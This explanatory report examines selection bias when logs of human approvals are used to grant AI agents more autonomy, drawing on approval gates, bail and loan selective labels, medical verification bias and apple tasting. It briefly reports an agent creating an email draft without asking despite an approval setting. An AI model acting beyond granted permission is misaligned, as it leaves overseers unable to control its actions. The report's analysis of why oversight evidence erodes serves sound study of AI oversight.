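# Selection bias when human approval records are used to grant AI agents more autonomy

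## How do human approvals become a reason to give an agent more autonomy?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling outside software or sending messages. This is roughly the definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Many agents have to ask a person before they take certain actions, and the software around them logs the answers. Companies and individual users then treat the log as the agent's track record, and reason that if people have approved nearly everything so far, the agent can probably go ahead without asking.

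This inference is open to selection bias, which occurs when the cases in a data set differ systematically from the cases one wants to judge. The log covers only the actions that reached a person. Once a kind of action runs automatically, people stop approving or rejecting it, so the log no longer shows whether automating it was a good idea.

### The approval gate

A proposed action is a step an agent is about to take, such as a file edit or a shell command. An approval gate is the rule that determines whether the action runs at once, is blocked, or waits for a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which deny rules first block dangerous actions unconditionally, allow rules then pass low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. The designer sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would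 do.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a gate of this kind. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks deny rules, then "ask" rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A built-in set of read-only commands normally runs without a prompt. Suppose the agent, in manual mode, wants to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. The user sees the command and can approve it once, approve it along with all later commands of the form `npm test *`, approve it and let an automatic mode make further decisions, or refuse. The second option, labelled "don't ask again", saves a rule to a settings file, so commands of that form run without a prompt in future sessions anywhere in the same repository.

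So the person has looked at one command and authorised a set of them. The set is fairly narrow for `npm test`, but others are much wider. For example, devbox is a tool that runs other commands inside a prepared environment, and the documentation warns that a hand-written rule for `devbox run *` also covers `devbox run rm -rf .`, a command for deleting files in bulk.

In this report, a *verdict* is a person's decision to approve or deny one proposed action, and the *approval record* is the log of actions sent to a person, with the verdict on each. The *outcome* is whether an action did harm when it ran. The verdict may not match the outcome, since a person can approve a command that wipes the wrong database or deny a harmless one because it wastes time. The *auto-approved region* is the set of actions that run without a verdict. The *candidate region* is the set of actions that people review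 now and that somebody proposes to automate. *Promotion* moves a class of actions into automatic approval, and *demotion* moves it back to human review.

Real products don't follow this scheme exactly. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked the user by default, but both appeared to have an AI model reviewing actions as well. In one test with the "Needs approval" setting on, Claude created an email draft without asking. A user who reads the approval record may therefore not know which actions the agent took without approval.

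### The usual inference

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* argues against approval prompts because they cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention, and because users accept 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. The company responded by replacing the human approver with an automated classifier.

An approval rate like 97% could mean that the agent rarely proposes anything a careful person would stop, or that people are not reading the prompts. Anthropic leans towards the second explanation, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. That comparison shows that users are willing to say no, but not how many of the approved commands deserved approval. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another way of doing the work, while most single commands are routine.

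A 97% approval rate can lead to fewer prompts whether people read the prompts or click through them, which is perhaps why the two explanations are seldom separated. If people read the prompts, the rate is evidence about the agent, but if they click through, it is mostly evidence about the people and gives no reason to trust the agent with more.

The approval percentage also depends on how proposals are counted. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, separates the proportions of all reviewed proposals that were approved, approved without any human change, and changed by a human. A reviewer might approve every database query, but only after correcting its time window or its target. The approval rate would then be 100% and the unmodified approval rate zero, and without review the agent would run every query uncorrected. Leaving rejected or timed-out proposals out of the count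 also raises the approval rate.

Jarmak cites one practitioner's suggestion that the rate of unmodified approvals should be roughly 95%, without a measurement to support it. Jarmak recommends that teams keep a separate record for each class of action. Hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely rotate credentials (replace the keys and passwords that programs use), because another restart can often fix a bad one, while a bad rotation can lock operators out of their own recovery tools.

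### Promotion rules on paper

Some designers have written the inference down as a formal rule. The fullest version is in *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), a paper from the vendor Pheo Inc. In it, an agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. At first the agent only observes. It then drafts in a sandbox, where a person reviews everything. At the next level, a person must approve its outputs before they have any external effect. At the top level, it acts alone under monitoring, and the person steps in only for exceptions.

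Except for the first step out of observation, which needs only a person's authorisation, promotion depends on a correction rate. Take a window W of N consecutive outputs for one skill, and let c(x) be 1 if output x required a human correction and 0 if it did not. The correction rate is

$$\rho(W) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x \in W} c(x)$$

Windows do not overlap. At window t, the skill moves up one level if and only if all of these hold:

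1. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier: $\rho(W_t) < \rho(W_{t-3})$.
2. The correction rate is at or below a fixed threshold: $\rho(W_t) \le \tau_{corr}$.
3. If a validated automatic quality scorer is available, at least a set proportion of the outputs in the window reach an acceptable score.
4. A person has explicitly authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

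Suppose the correction rate is measured over windows of 50 outputs and the threshold is 5%. An agent that needs 4 corrections in its first window and 1 in its fourth has gone from 8% to 2%, and it qualifies once somebody signs. The system can return a skill to closer review without a signature, and does so when the correction rate rises above a separate limit or when the inputs look too different from what the agent has seen before. To regain the level, the skill must pass the whole test again and receive a new authorisation.

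The first condition is weaker than it looks. If an agent's true correction rate stays at 2%, a window of 50 will still show fewer corrections than the one three windows earlier about 35% of the time, by chance. An agent that has never needed a correction cannot pass, because its count cannot fall below zero. The decision therefore depends mostly on the threshold and on the person who signs.

A larger problem is that the rule counts corrections but includes no measure of outcomes. Weber and Taneja warn that a low count may come from a competent agent or from "a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully". They recommend monitoring reviewers' engagement and running periodic seeded checks, in which someone plants test cases to see whether the reviewer catches them, but neither is a condition for promotion. Their small pilot used a language model to score output quality and did not test whether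 skills behaved well after promotion.

Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, an open specification for logging joint work by people and agents, do bring outcomes in. An agent starts in shadow mode, where the system records its output but does not deliver it. In trial mode people review every result, and in production mode the operator's policy decides what they review. The sample rule for moving up requires:

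- a minimum number of tasks;
- no critical incidents and no policy violations;
- rates of rejection and of override (a human approving a changed version) below set ceilings;
- a rate of abstention, meaning tasks the agent declined to decide, within an expected band;
- sign-off by a human.

The protocol sets no numerical thresholds because acceptable levels differ between domains. The value of a zero-incident requirement depends on how well incidents are detected. Shahid and colleagues also caution against automatically treating overrides as ground truth, because reviewers can be rushed or biased.

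Both of these rules still require a person to sign off, but *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts its own threshold for acting without approval. After each decision by the developer, the software updates a statistical model that scores proposed actions on 13 features, including the counts of earlier approvals and denials. Actions that score high enough run without asking the developer. Five approvals on a utility file, for example, make it easier for actions on that file to run without asking in later sessions. The evaluation used simulated developers and 11 write operations, and the agent checked in 6 times for a cautious developer and 4 times for a permissive one. A language model then judged those check-ins against the developer's stated preferences. The test therefore gives evidence about whether the agent follows what the developer wants,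 but it did not measure whether the actions that run without approval are harmless.

### How users widen autonomy in practice

Most people who stop reviewing an agent's actions follow no written rule. In the February 2026 study, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent on 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping), while more experienced users interrupted it on around 9%.

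Anthropic thinks users change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. New users approve each step beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and advises against rules that require a human to approve every action.

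That is plausible, but there are other explanations, some of which appear in the study. Manual approval was the default setting, so part of the rise may come from users eventually changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. Software is also unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it before release. Finally, the figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Some of the rise may come from these heavy users having different habits from the start.

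The most common reason for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). These reasons mostly concern the direction and pace of the work, so we can learn little from them about how often a monitoring user would catch a dangerous command before it ran.

Evidence from outside the company partly supports this. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, found substantial pushback even from users who left all the code writing to the agent. Much of it came as correction prompts after the agent had finished a turn, when its actions had already run. These users were paying some attention but still missed a good deal, and the code changes from their sessions introduced security vulnerabilities at roughly 3.8 times the rate of human-only changes.

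By summer 2026, many users had granted permissions that lasted beyond a single session. Anthropic reports that, as of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing allow-rule for shell commands by hand. It counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% with rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly equivalent because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. The share with a hand-written rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. In addition, 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions began in that mode. These are all promotions in the sense defined above, typically made by one person for their own convenience, without a window, threshold or count of outcomes.

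### A running example

Suppose a company runs an agent that proposes 100,000 actions a month. Of these, 80,000 already run automatically and 20,000 go to human reviewers. They have approved nearly everything, so a manager proposes to automate 15,000 of the 20,000.

| Region | Actions a month | Now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80,000 | automatic | automatic |
| B | 15,000 | human review | automatic |
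| C | 5,000 | human review | human review |

Region A is the auto-approved region and B is the candidate region. Auto-approval is attractive because it cuts the reviewers' load by three quarters. Suppose that 0.5% of the actions in B, or 75 a month, are harmful, and that nobody at the company knows this figure.

If the reviewers deny exactly those 75 actions, the approval rate in B is 99.5%. If they approve every action, it is 100%. Both rates clear a 95% cutoff, and they differ by only half a percentage point even though the first reviewers are perfect and the second are useless. Automating B would let through 75 harmful actions a month that perfect reviewers had been stopping, whereas useless reviewers were already approving them.

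## Which cases are missing from the approval record?

To judge the manager's proposal, the company would want to know four things about each of its 100,000 monthly actions:

- $X$, the features that the software logs, such as the command, the files it touches and the user's settings;
- $R$, which is 1 if the approval gate routed the action to a person and 0 if it did not;
- $V$, the verdict, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial;
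- $Y$, the outcome, which is 1 if the action does harm when it runs and 0 if it does not.

A well-kept log has $X$ and $R$ for every action. Values of $V$ and $Y$ are sometimes missing, depending on how the gate handled the action.

| What happened | $R$ | $V$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action ran automatically | 0 | missing | exists, but unknown unless somebody checks or notices harm |
| A person approved it | 1 | 1 | exists, but unknown unless somebody checks or notices harm |
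| A person denied it | 1 | 0 | never came about |
| A rule blocked it | 0 | missing | never came about |

Verdicts and outcomes are both missing for some actions. A verdict exists only if the gate sent the action to a person, and an outcome exists only if the action ran. Even then, the company learns of a harmful outcome only if somebody notices the harm.

Some of these outcomes are easier to recover than others. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on automated decisions about people, distinguishes two kinds of missing labels (the outcomes of cases): those that exist but are hidden, and those that come to exist only if the decision-maker accepts the case. The outcome of an automatic command is the first kind, since an auditor can check later whether the command deleted the wrong files. A command that never ran has no outcome to check, although an engineer could sometimes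 run it in a disposable copy of the system to see what happens.

Even for actions that ran, the data may contain only a proxy for the outcome. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish the outcome decision-makers care about, such as reoffending, from the proxy that gets recorded, such as re-arrest. For an agent, the proxy is often an incident report. A leaked password can go unreported for months, and a team may blame something else for problems caused by a bad configuration change. An action with no incident report may have been harmless, or nobody may have checked.

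Suppose the reviewers in the running example deny 100 of the 15,000 monthly actions in region B: 60 of the 75 harmful ones, and 40 harmless ones that they disliked for other reasons. The other 15 harmful actions run. If the company notices 40% of the harm that occurs, it logs 6 incidents. More generally, let $h$ be the share of proposals that are harmful, $s$ the share of those that reviewers catch, and $d$ the share of the remaining harm that the company notices. The recorded incident rate is then

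$$h(1-s)d = 0.005 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.0004$$

or 0.04%, when the true share of harmful proposals is 0.5%. The figure could be this low because the agent is careful, because the reviewers are, or because the company is bad at detecting harm. Automating B takes away the reviewers, so $s$ drops to zero. Harmful actions that run would go from 15 to 75 a month, and logged incidents from 6 to 30.

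The company could instead use the verdicts as labels and count every denial as a harmful action. That gives 100 harmful proposals a month, which is fairly close to the true 75, but only because the 15 misses partly offset the 40 false alarms. Treating verdicts as outcomes also requires two assumptions that *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of approval gates for coding agents, identifies behind such gates: that there is a correct answer to whether an action is too risky to run automatically, and that the reviewer is always available and reliable.

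### Three harm rates

With 100 denials, the approval rate in region B is 99.3%. People use figures like this to argue about three quantities, often without saying which one they mean:

- $h_A$, the share of actions in region A that do harm;
- $h_B$, the share of actions proposed in region B that would do harm if they ran, with the gate as it is today;
- $h_B^{auto}$, the share of actions in region B that would do harm once B is automatic.

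There are no verdicts for region A, so the approval record gives no information about its harm rate, $h_A$. If $h_A$ were 0.01%, actions in region A would cause harm 8 times a month. If it were 1%, they would cause harm 800 times a month, and the approval record would look the same. The designers presumably put the safer actions into A, which is a reason to expect a low rate, but that expectation relies on trusting the designers and is not supported by the record.

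The record does provide evidence about $h_B$. While people review region B, they give every proposal there a verdict, and these verdicts are useful to the extent that the reviewers are accurate. But the manager has to leave out the 5,000 reviewed actions in region C, and no new evidence comes in after promotion.

The decision depends on $h_B^{auto}$, but the record contains no cases that could be used to estimate it, because no action in B has yet run without a person looking at it first. $h_B^{auto}$ would equal $h_B$ if removing the gate changed nothing else. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) spells out the assumption that this kind of reasoning needs, which is that the outcome of a case depends only on the decision applied to it, not on how anyone reached that decision or on the decisions about other cases.

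An agent's action may not have the same outcome when it runs automatically as when a user approves it. A user who has just approved a command is at the keyboard and may stop it halfway, while an automatic command may run with nobody watching. The decisions also affect one another, since an agent that is denied will usually propose something else, and a mistake at one step can spoil the next twenty. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as a general problem, in which deploying a decision rule changes the later actions and outcomes that people want to predict.

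The change could be an increase or a decrease. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes Anthropic's figures on experienced users as a sign that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. If the company's reviewers switched to watching sessions as they run, $h_B^{auto}$ might be lower than $h_B$. Promotion could also help region C, because reviewers with fewer requests to read might catch more of what is left. *Oversight Has a Capacity* contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests a day and reads each carefully with one who gets five hundred and is clicking through by the three-hundredth.

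### Bail, loans and selective labels

Researchers ran into this problem well before there were AI agents to approve. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named it in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In one of their examples, a judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail, and the court learns whether the defendant would fail to appear only if the judge grants release. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced the same gap in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, when they asked whether an algorithm could improve on judges' bail decisions. Their data came from the judges' earlier decisions and showed crime outcomes only for released defendants, so they had no outcome to check when a judge jailed somebody whom the algorithm would have released.

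The 2017 paper also allows for facts that influence both the human decision and the outcome but are missing from the data. Its method, contraction, uses differences between decision-makers to compare them with an algorithm despite these gaps. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) lists hiring, insurance, tax auditing and government inspections among the fields where the problem occurs.

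D'Amour met this problem while consulting for a company that wanted to automate decisions on very small loans. When the AI system would have refused a loan that human officers had made, repayment data showed whether the borrower defaulted. There was no such data for loans the system would have made but the officers had refused. Giving an agent more autonomy always moves in that more lenient direction. A company can use its old records to test a stricter approval gate, but it needs further assumptions or new data to test one that lets through actions people have been stopping.

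Agents can also generate selective labels without human involvement. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a low-compute model scores each candidate step, such as a call to an outside tool, and a higher-compute model executes the steps that score above a threshold. The results then update the low-compute model. Unless the designers deliberately let some steps below the threshold run, those steps produce no results that could correct a score that was too low.

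The comparison with bail has limits. A judge decides every bail case, but 80,000 of the company's 100,000 actions have no verdict. Courts also record missed hearings, and few companies keep a similar record of the effects of an agent's commands. Finally, judges jail many defendants, while people deny very few of an agent's proposals.

The low denial rate actually helps the company. D’Amour uses the term "ambiguous set" for the cases that humans refused and the new system would accept, and the uncertainty about the new system grows with the size of this set. In region B it contains only the 100 denied actions. Suppose the company investigated every approved action in B and found all 15 harmful ones. Then

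$$\frac{15}{15{,}000} \;\le\; h_B \;\le\; \frac{15+100}{15{,}000}$$

which puts $h_B$ between 0.10% and 0.77%. The lower end assumes that every denied action was harmless, and the upper end that every one was harmful. That is a fairly narrow range, and it requires no faith in the reviewers' judgement.

Without the investigation, the company knows only that 6 actions were harmful and has no checked outcome for the other 14,994, so $h_B$ could in principle be as high as 100%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from approvals that nobody followed up, rather than from denials.

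### When the reviewer knows more than the log

Following up every approval would be expensive, so analysts often fill the gaps with an assumption. The usual one is that outcomes are *missing at random*, a term that goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin in 1976. It means that whether an outcome is missing depends only on things that the data contain. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) places selective labels within this older theory of missing data, and notes that the assumption holds if the selection depends only on observed features. Applied to the company's reviewed and unreviewed actions, it implies that

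$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid X=x,\, R=1) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid X=x,\, R=0)$$

One assumption is that reviewed and unreviewed actions are equally likely to be harmful if they look the same in the log. The matching assumption for denials is that the same is true of approved and denied actions.

Outcomes are *missing not at random* when a factor the log doesn't record, usually written $Z$, influences both the decision and the harm. Balachandar and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whom to test for a disease. The doctor can see how much pain a patient is in, but the data set doesn't record it. Tested patients then have a different risk from untested patients with the same recorded features.

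Reviewers of an agent's actions often have this sort of knowledge. Suppose an agent proposes the same database command 1,000 times, with identical log entries. In 40 cases the command would hit the live customer database and do harm. The reviewers know from a team chat which database is in use, and they deny 36 of the 40. Of the 964 commands they approve, 4 (0.41%) do harm. An analyst who assumes that outcomes are missing at random applies the same rate to the 36 denied commands, and concludes that about 4 commands in 1,000 would do harm if all of them ran automatically, when in fact 40 would. Better reviewers would make this error larger, because if they had denied all 40 harmful commands, the analyst's estimate would be zero.

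Hidden context can also bias the estimate in the opposite direction. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines the prediction of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from electrocardiograms. Whether a patient gets tested depends partly on clinical information that the electrocardiogram does not contain. When this information reveals disease that the electrocardiogram cannot show, normal-looking recordings become associated with higher risk among tested patients but not among untested ones. Similarly, a user might leave approval prompts on when working on a live server and turn them off in a throwaway test environment. Ordinary-looking commands would then be more dangerous in the reviewed sessions than in the unreviewed ones, and an estimate based on the reviewed sessions would overstate the risk in the rest.

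An approval gate that routes actions by fixed rules on logged features formally satisfies the assumption, because nothing outside the log affects who reviews what, but this doesn't make the comparison possible. If a rule always lets `git status` run, there are no reviewed `git status` commands to compare with the unreviewed ones, and the left-hand side of the equation above is undefined. Analysts therefore also need *positivity*, or *overlap*, which requires every kind of case of interest to have a review probability (the known chance that the gate sends it to a person) above zero. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single estimate only when it assumes both missingness at random and strict overlap. When the decision-maker sees more than the data contain, it can give only a range, and only for some ways of scoring errors.

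Region A fails the overlap condition, and the denials in region B probably violate the missing-at-random assumption. Collecting another year of the same records would not fix either problem.

One way to fill in the missing outcomes of denied actions is to trust reviewers' decisions where they agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding data on this basis when there is reason to think the agreement comes from expertise. This may be sensible for denials, since someone had to stop and object, but it is riskier for approvals, because users who click through out of habit are also very consistent.

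### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have a closely related problem with diagnostic tests. To measure a test's sensitivity, the share of sick people it flags, they need to know who is sick, which may take a biopsy. Doctors mostly order biopsies for people who test positive, so analyzing only the biopsied patients gives a distorted estimate of sensitivity. This is called *verification bias*, and Begg and Greenes published a widely used correction for it in 1983.

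*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates verification bias with an invented group of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The last column below extrapolates the biopsy results to all patients with the same scan result.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Estimated disease in the whole group |
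|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan flagged 50 of the 55 who had cancer, a sensitivity of 91%. But 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with 40 of the 400 with normal scans, so most of the cancers that the scan missed are not in the data. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. This gives about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans (50/75 of 100) and 50 among those with normal scans (5/40 of 400). The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%. Specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test clears, rises from 58% to 91%.

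The effect can be nearly as large in real data. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues, 2026) reports on nurses in Uganda who screened schoolchildren for rheumatic heart disease with handheld ultrasound. Every child with a positive screen had a full examination, but only about 3,300 of the nearly 10,700 with a negative screen did. The nurses' sensitivity was 80.3% among the fully examined children and 60.0% after correction.

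An approval gate is also a screening test, with human review as the follow-up. Suppose careful review of regions B and C finds 175 harmful proposals a month, and the company hears of 8 incidents in region A. The gate then appears to send 175 of 183 harmful actions to a person, a sensitivity of 96%. But if the true harm rate in A is 0.5%, A contains 400 harmful actions a month, and the gate sends only 175 of 575 to a person, a sensitivity of 30%.

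The company could not simply apply the medical correction to its 8 incidents because, as Cronin and Vickers note, it assumes that only the test result influenced who got a biopsy. Companies tend to examine an automatic action because something has gone wrong, so the actions they have examined are far from typical, and scaling up from them would exaggerate the harm. The correction is also unreliable when the follow-up finds few missed cases, because the count could easily have been one higher or lower. In the cancer example, if 2 of the 40 patients biopsied after a normal scan have the disease, the corrected sensitivity is 77%. If 1 does, it is 87%, and if none do, it is 100%. Similarly, a company that checks 40 automatic actions and finds no harm has learned little about the other 79,960.

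The follow-up may also differ between the groups. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, describes how bias can arise in either direction when patients who miss the main follow-up test get another one instead. A company makes this mistake when it judges region B by its denials and region A by its incident reports. In the running example, B has 100 denials in 15,000 actions and A has 8 incidents in 80,000, so A appears about 67 times safer. If A's true harm rate were 0.5%, the two regions would be equally dangerous.

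## What happens to the evidence once approval becomes automatic?

If the company accepts the manager's proposal and makes approval automatic in region B, reviewers will stop giving the 15,000 verdicts a month they used to give on actions there. The company will then lose its main source of data on whether the decision was right.

The opposite mistake is easier to correct. If B were harmless and the company kept it under review, the reviewers would keep approving 15,000 harmless actions a month. That would waste a lot of their time, but their reviews would also produce the evidence for automating B.

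*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that software can learn from the user's behaviour which actions no longer need approval. If the user always approves web searches, for example, the agent can start running them automatically. The software still logs these actions for audit, but the log shows what the agent did, not whether a person would have allowed it.

Repeated testing makes the problem worse. Suppose a team automates any class of actions that gets through a window of 50 reviews without a denial, and the reviewers deny every harmful action. A class in which 5% of actions are harmful has an 8% chance of passing a given window ($0.95^{50}$). If it fails, it stays under review and can pass a later window, so over twelve windows it has a 62% chance of passing at least once. Nobody tests it after that, so the auto-approved region tends to collect classes that passed by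 luck.

### A model update in region B

Suppose the vendor updates the model behind the agent, and the new version is worse at the kind of work in region B. Harmful actions there double from 75 to 150 a month, while region C doesn't change. The table below uses the earlier assumptions that reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions in B and also deny 40 harmless ones, and that the company notices 40% of the harm that occurs. The new assumption is that reviewers deny 100 of the 5,000 actions in C.

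| Monthly figure | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions proposed in B | 75 | 150 |
| Denials in B, if B were still under review | 100 | 160 |
| Verdicts in B, now that B is automatic | 0 | 0 |
| Approval rate in C | 98% | 98% |
| Logged incidents from B, now that B is automatic | 30 | 60 |

If B had stayed under review, the company would probably have noticed within a month. Chance alone moves a count of 100 denials by about 10 in either direction, so 60 extra would stand out. With B automatic, the company has an approval rate only for C, and that rate stays at 98%.

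The overall approval rate does change at one point, but only because promotion removes the easier cases from the record. With B and C both under review, reviewers denied 200 of 20,000 actions, an approval rate of 99%. After promotion, the rate fell to 98%, although the agent had not changed.

The company still has its incident reports, which double from 30 a month to 60. How much they help depends on how much of the harm the company notices, and how soon. If it noticed 2% of the harm instead of 40%, the expected number of reports would rise from 1.5 a month to 3, which is hard to tell from chance.

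A demotion rule may not help either. Weber and Taneja's scheme demotes a skill when its correction rate gets too high, but at the top level of autonomy there are few corrections to count. Its other trigger, unfamiliar inputs, would miss a new model that handles familiar requests badly.

A vendor with many customers has a better chance of detecting the change than this one company, because some users are still prompted to approve or reject actions that others have automated. However, those users may not be typical of the rest.

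### A simulated gate that learns when to ask

A more sophisticated gate could learn from the verdicts and ask only when it is unsure. Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, simulated one. The model assumes that a supervisor has some tolerance $f(x)$ for each action and its context, $x$, and approves with probability

$$\Pr(\text{approve} \mid x) = \Phi(f(x))$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A tolerance of 0 means a 50% chance of approval, and a tolerance of 2 means about 98%. The gate estimates $f$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value for a new case from similar cases and also gives the uncertainty of the prediction. If the supervisor approves file writes in one folder, the predicted approval for writes in a similar folder goes up too. Older verdicts count for less.

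From the predicted approval probability $\hat p(x)$, the gate chooses one of three responses:

- allow the action if $\hat p(x)$ is above a high threshold;
- block it if $\hat p(x)$ is below a low threshold;
- ask the supervisor if $\hat p(x)$ is in between.

The simulated agent had 18 tools, which it used on targets with 8 levels of sensitivity in 7 kinds of task. The simulated supervisor became more permissive as trust built up, until an abrupt reset at step 750. Ou did six runs of 1,500 decisions, each with a different random seed. The gate learned during the first 560 decisions. Ou used the next 490, the validation phase, to set the two thresholds, and kept them fixed for the last 450 while the model continued to learn.

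In the validation phase, the gate decided 68% of actions without asking, and 97.3% of those decisions were correct. The false-allow rate, which covers actions the gate let through but should not have, was 2.4%. A simpler gate that learned about each tool separately decided every action itself and was right only 69% of the time. In the last phase, Ou's gate decided 64% of actions with 99.7% accuracy. Over the two phases it asked 508 questions, compared with 940 for a gate that always asked.

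"Correct" means the gate did what the simulated supervisor wanted. The simulation has no outcomes, so it can't show whether the allowed actions were safe. The 97.3% also comes from the same decisions that Ou used to set the thresholds. That would normally inflate the figure, but accuracy was even higher in the last phase.

Ou also tested whether a gate learns well by asking only in the uncertain band. With the same number of questions, this gate got 76.5% of the decisions near the boundary right, compared with 78.4% for a gate that asked at random. Ou attributes the difference to regions that leave the ask band once the model becomes confident about them and are "never re-probed". If the supervisor's tolerance changes in such a region, the gate collects no new verdicts that would show the change, and giving old verdicts less weight does not by itself produce new ones.

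The evidence for this explanation is weak. The gap is 1.9 percentage points, and the results varied between runs with standard deviations of 2.2 and 4.2 points, so the gap is about as large as its own standard error. Ou calls it small and noisy, and puts more weight on its direction, which was the same in a second comparison with five seeds:

| Condition | Asking when uncertain | Asking at random |
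|---|---|---|
| No reset | 80.6% | 83.9% |
| Reset at step 750 | 75.8% | 76.2% |

The gap was smaller with the reset, whereas we would expect it to be larger if outdated estimates were the main problem. An early mistake that the gate never revisits could explain a gap without any reset, but Ou did not test this separately. In this simulation, asking only when uncertain seems to have had no advantage over asking at random, but the results don't establish that asking at random is better.

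The high accuracy after the reset is not very reassuring about region B, either. The supervisor's loss of trust seems to have affected many kinds of action, so the gate could detect it from the actions it still sent to the supervisor. The share of actions the gate allowed fell sharply after step 750 and then recovered. In the running example, however, only the automated actions get worse, so the supervisor's verdicts on other actions would not reveal the problem.

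Ou's explanation has some support from outside the simulation. *Active learning using region-based sampling* (2023) presents a method that chooses which cases to label by combining targeted questions with background sampling of the entire space. The method includes background sampling because a label that looked settled for a large neighbourhood can be wrong for a smaller one inside it. For example, an agent's shell commands could look safe as a group while the few that touch backups are unsafe.

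### Apple tasting

The general version of this problem is called *apple tasting* and has a well-developed theory. In the protocol from *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000), a learner sees a series of items, accepts or rejects each one, and finds out whether an item was good or bad only if it accepts it.

Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, describe a version close to an approval gate. An inspector at a packing plant looks at each apple and decides whether to taste it. Tasting a good apple wastes it, and letting a bad one through sends it to market, but only tasting shows which kind it was. Grant and Leslie mention credit card fraud as a practical case, since a company learns at once whether a transaction is fraudulent only if it investigates. For an agent, tasting corresponds to sending an action to review. With the cost of one unnecessary review as the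 unit, the costs are:

| Decision | Harmless action | Harmful action | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it run | 0 | $l_{01}$ | none |
| Send it to review | 1 | $l_{11}$ | whether it is harmful |

If an action is harmful with probability $p$, review is the cheaper choice when

$$1 + (l_{11}-1)\,p < l_{01}\,p$$

Suppose that each review counts as 1 unit of loss, whether or not the action is harmful, and that each harmful action that runs counts as 150. Reviewing all of region B then means a loss of 15,000 units a month. Before the update, automating B meant a loss of 75 × 150 = 11,250, so the manager was right to propose it. After the update, the loss is 150 × 150 = 22,500, so the company should go back to review, but no new verdicts show this.

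This comparison assumes that review always reveals the truth. Human reviewers make mistakes, so a real company would learn less from each review than the theory assumes.

### Why a learner can stay wrong

A *greedy* learner always picks the option that looks best on the data so far and never tries another just to learn more about it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a simple example in which the learner tries each option once and from then on picks the one with the best average result. With probability 1/4, it drops the better option after one unlucky try and never tries it again. This happens because the learner sees only the results of the options it picks. If it saw the result of every option each time, the same greedy rule would work.

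More data at the start does not always prevent this. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that a greedy learner can fail even after a random starting sample. In the paper's construction, a tenth of the cases are of one kind, which has nothing in common with the others. If these cases are in truth only just good enough to accept, there is a fixed chance that the learner's estimate of them falls below the cutoff. The learner then accepts no more of them, and its losses grow in proportion to time.

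In this proof the cases are close to the cutoff, so each mistake causes only a small loss. The loss has no such limit if harm rises after promotion, because Region B could have been clearly safe when the company automated it and become clearly dangerous later.

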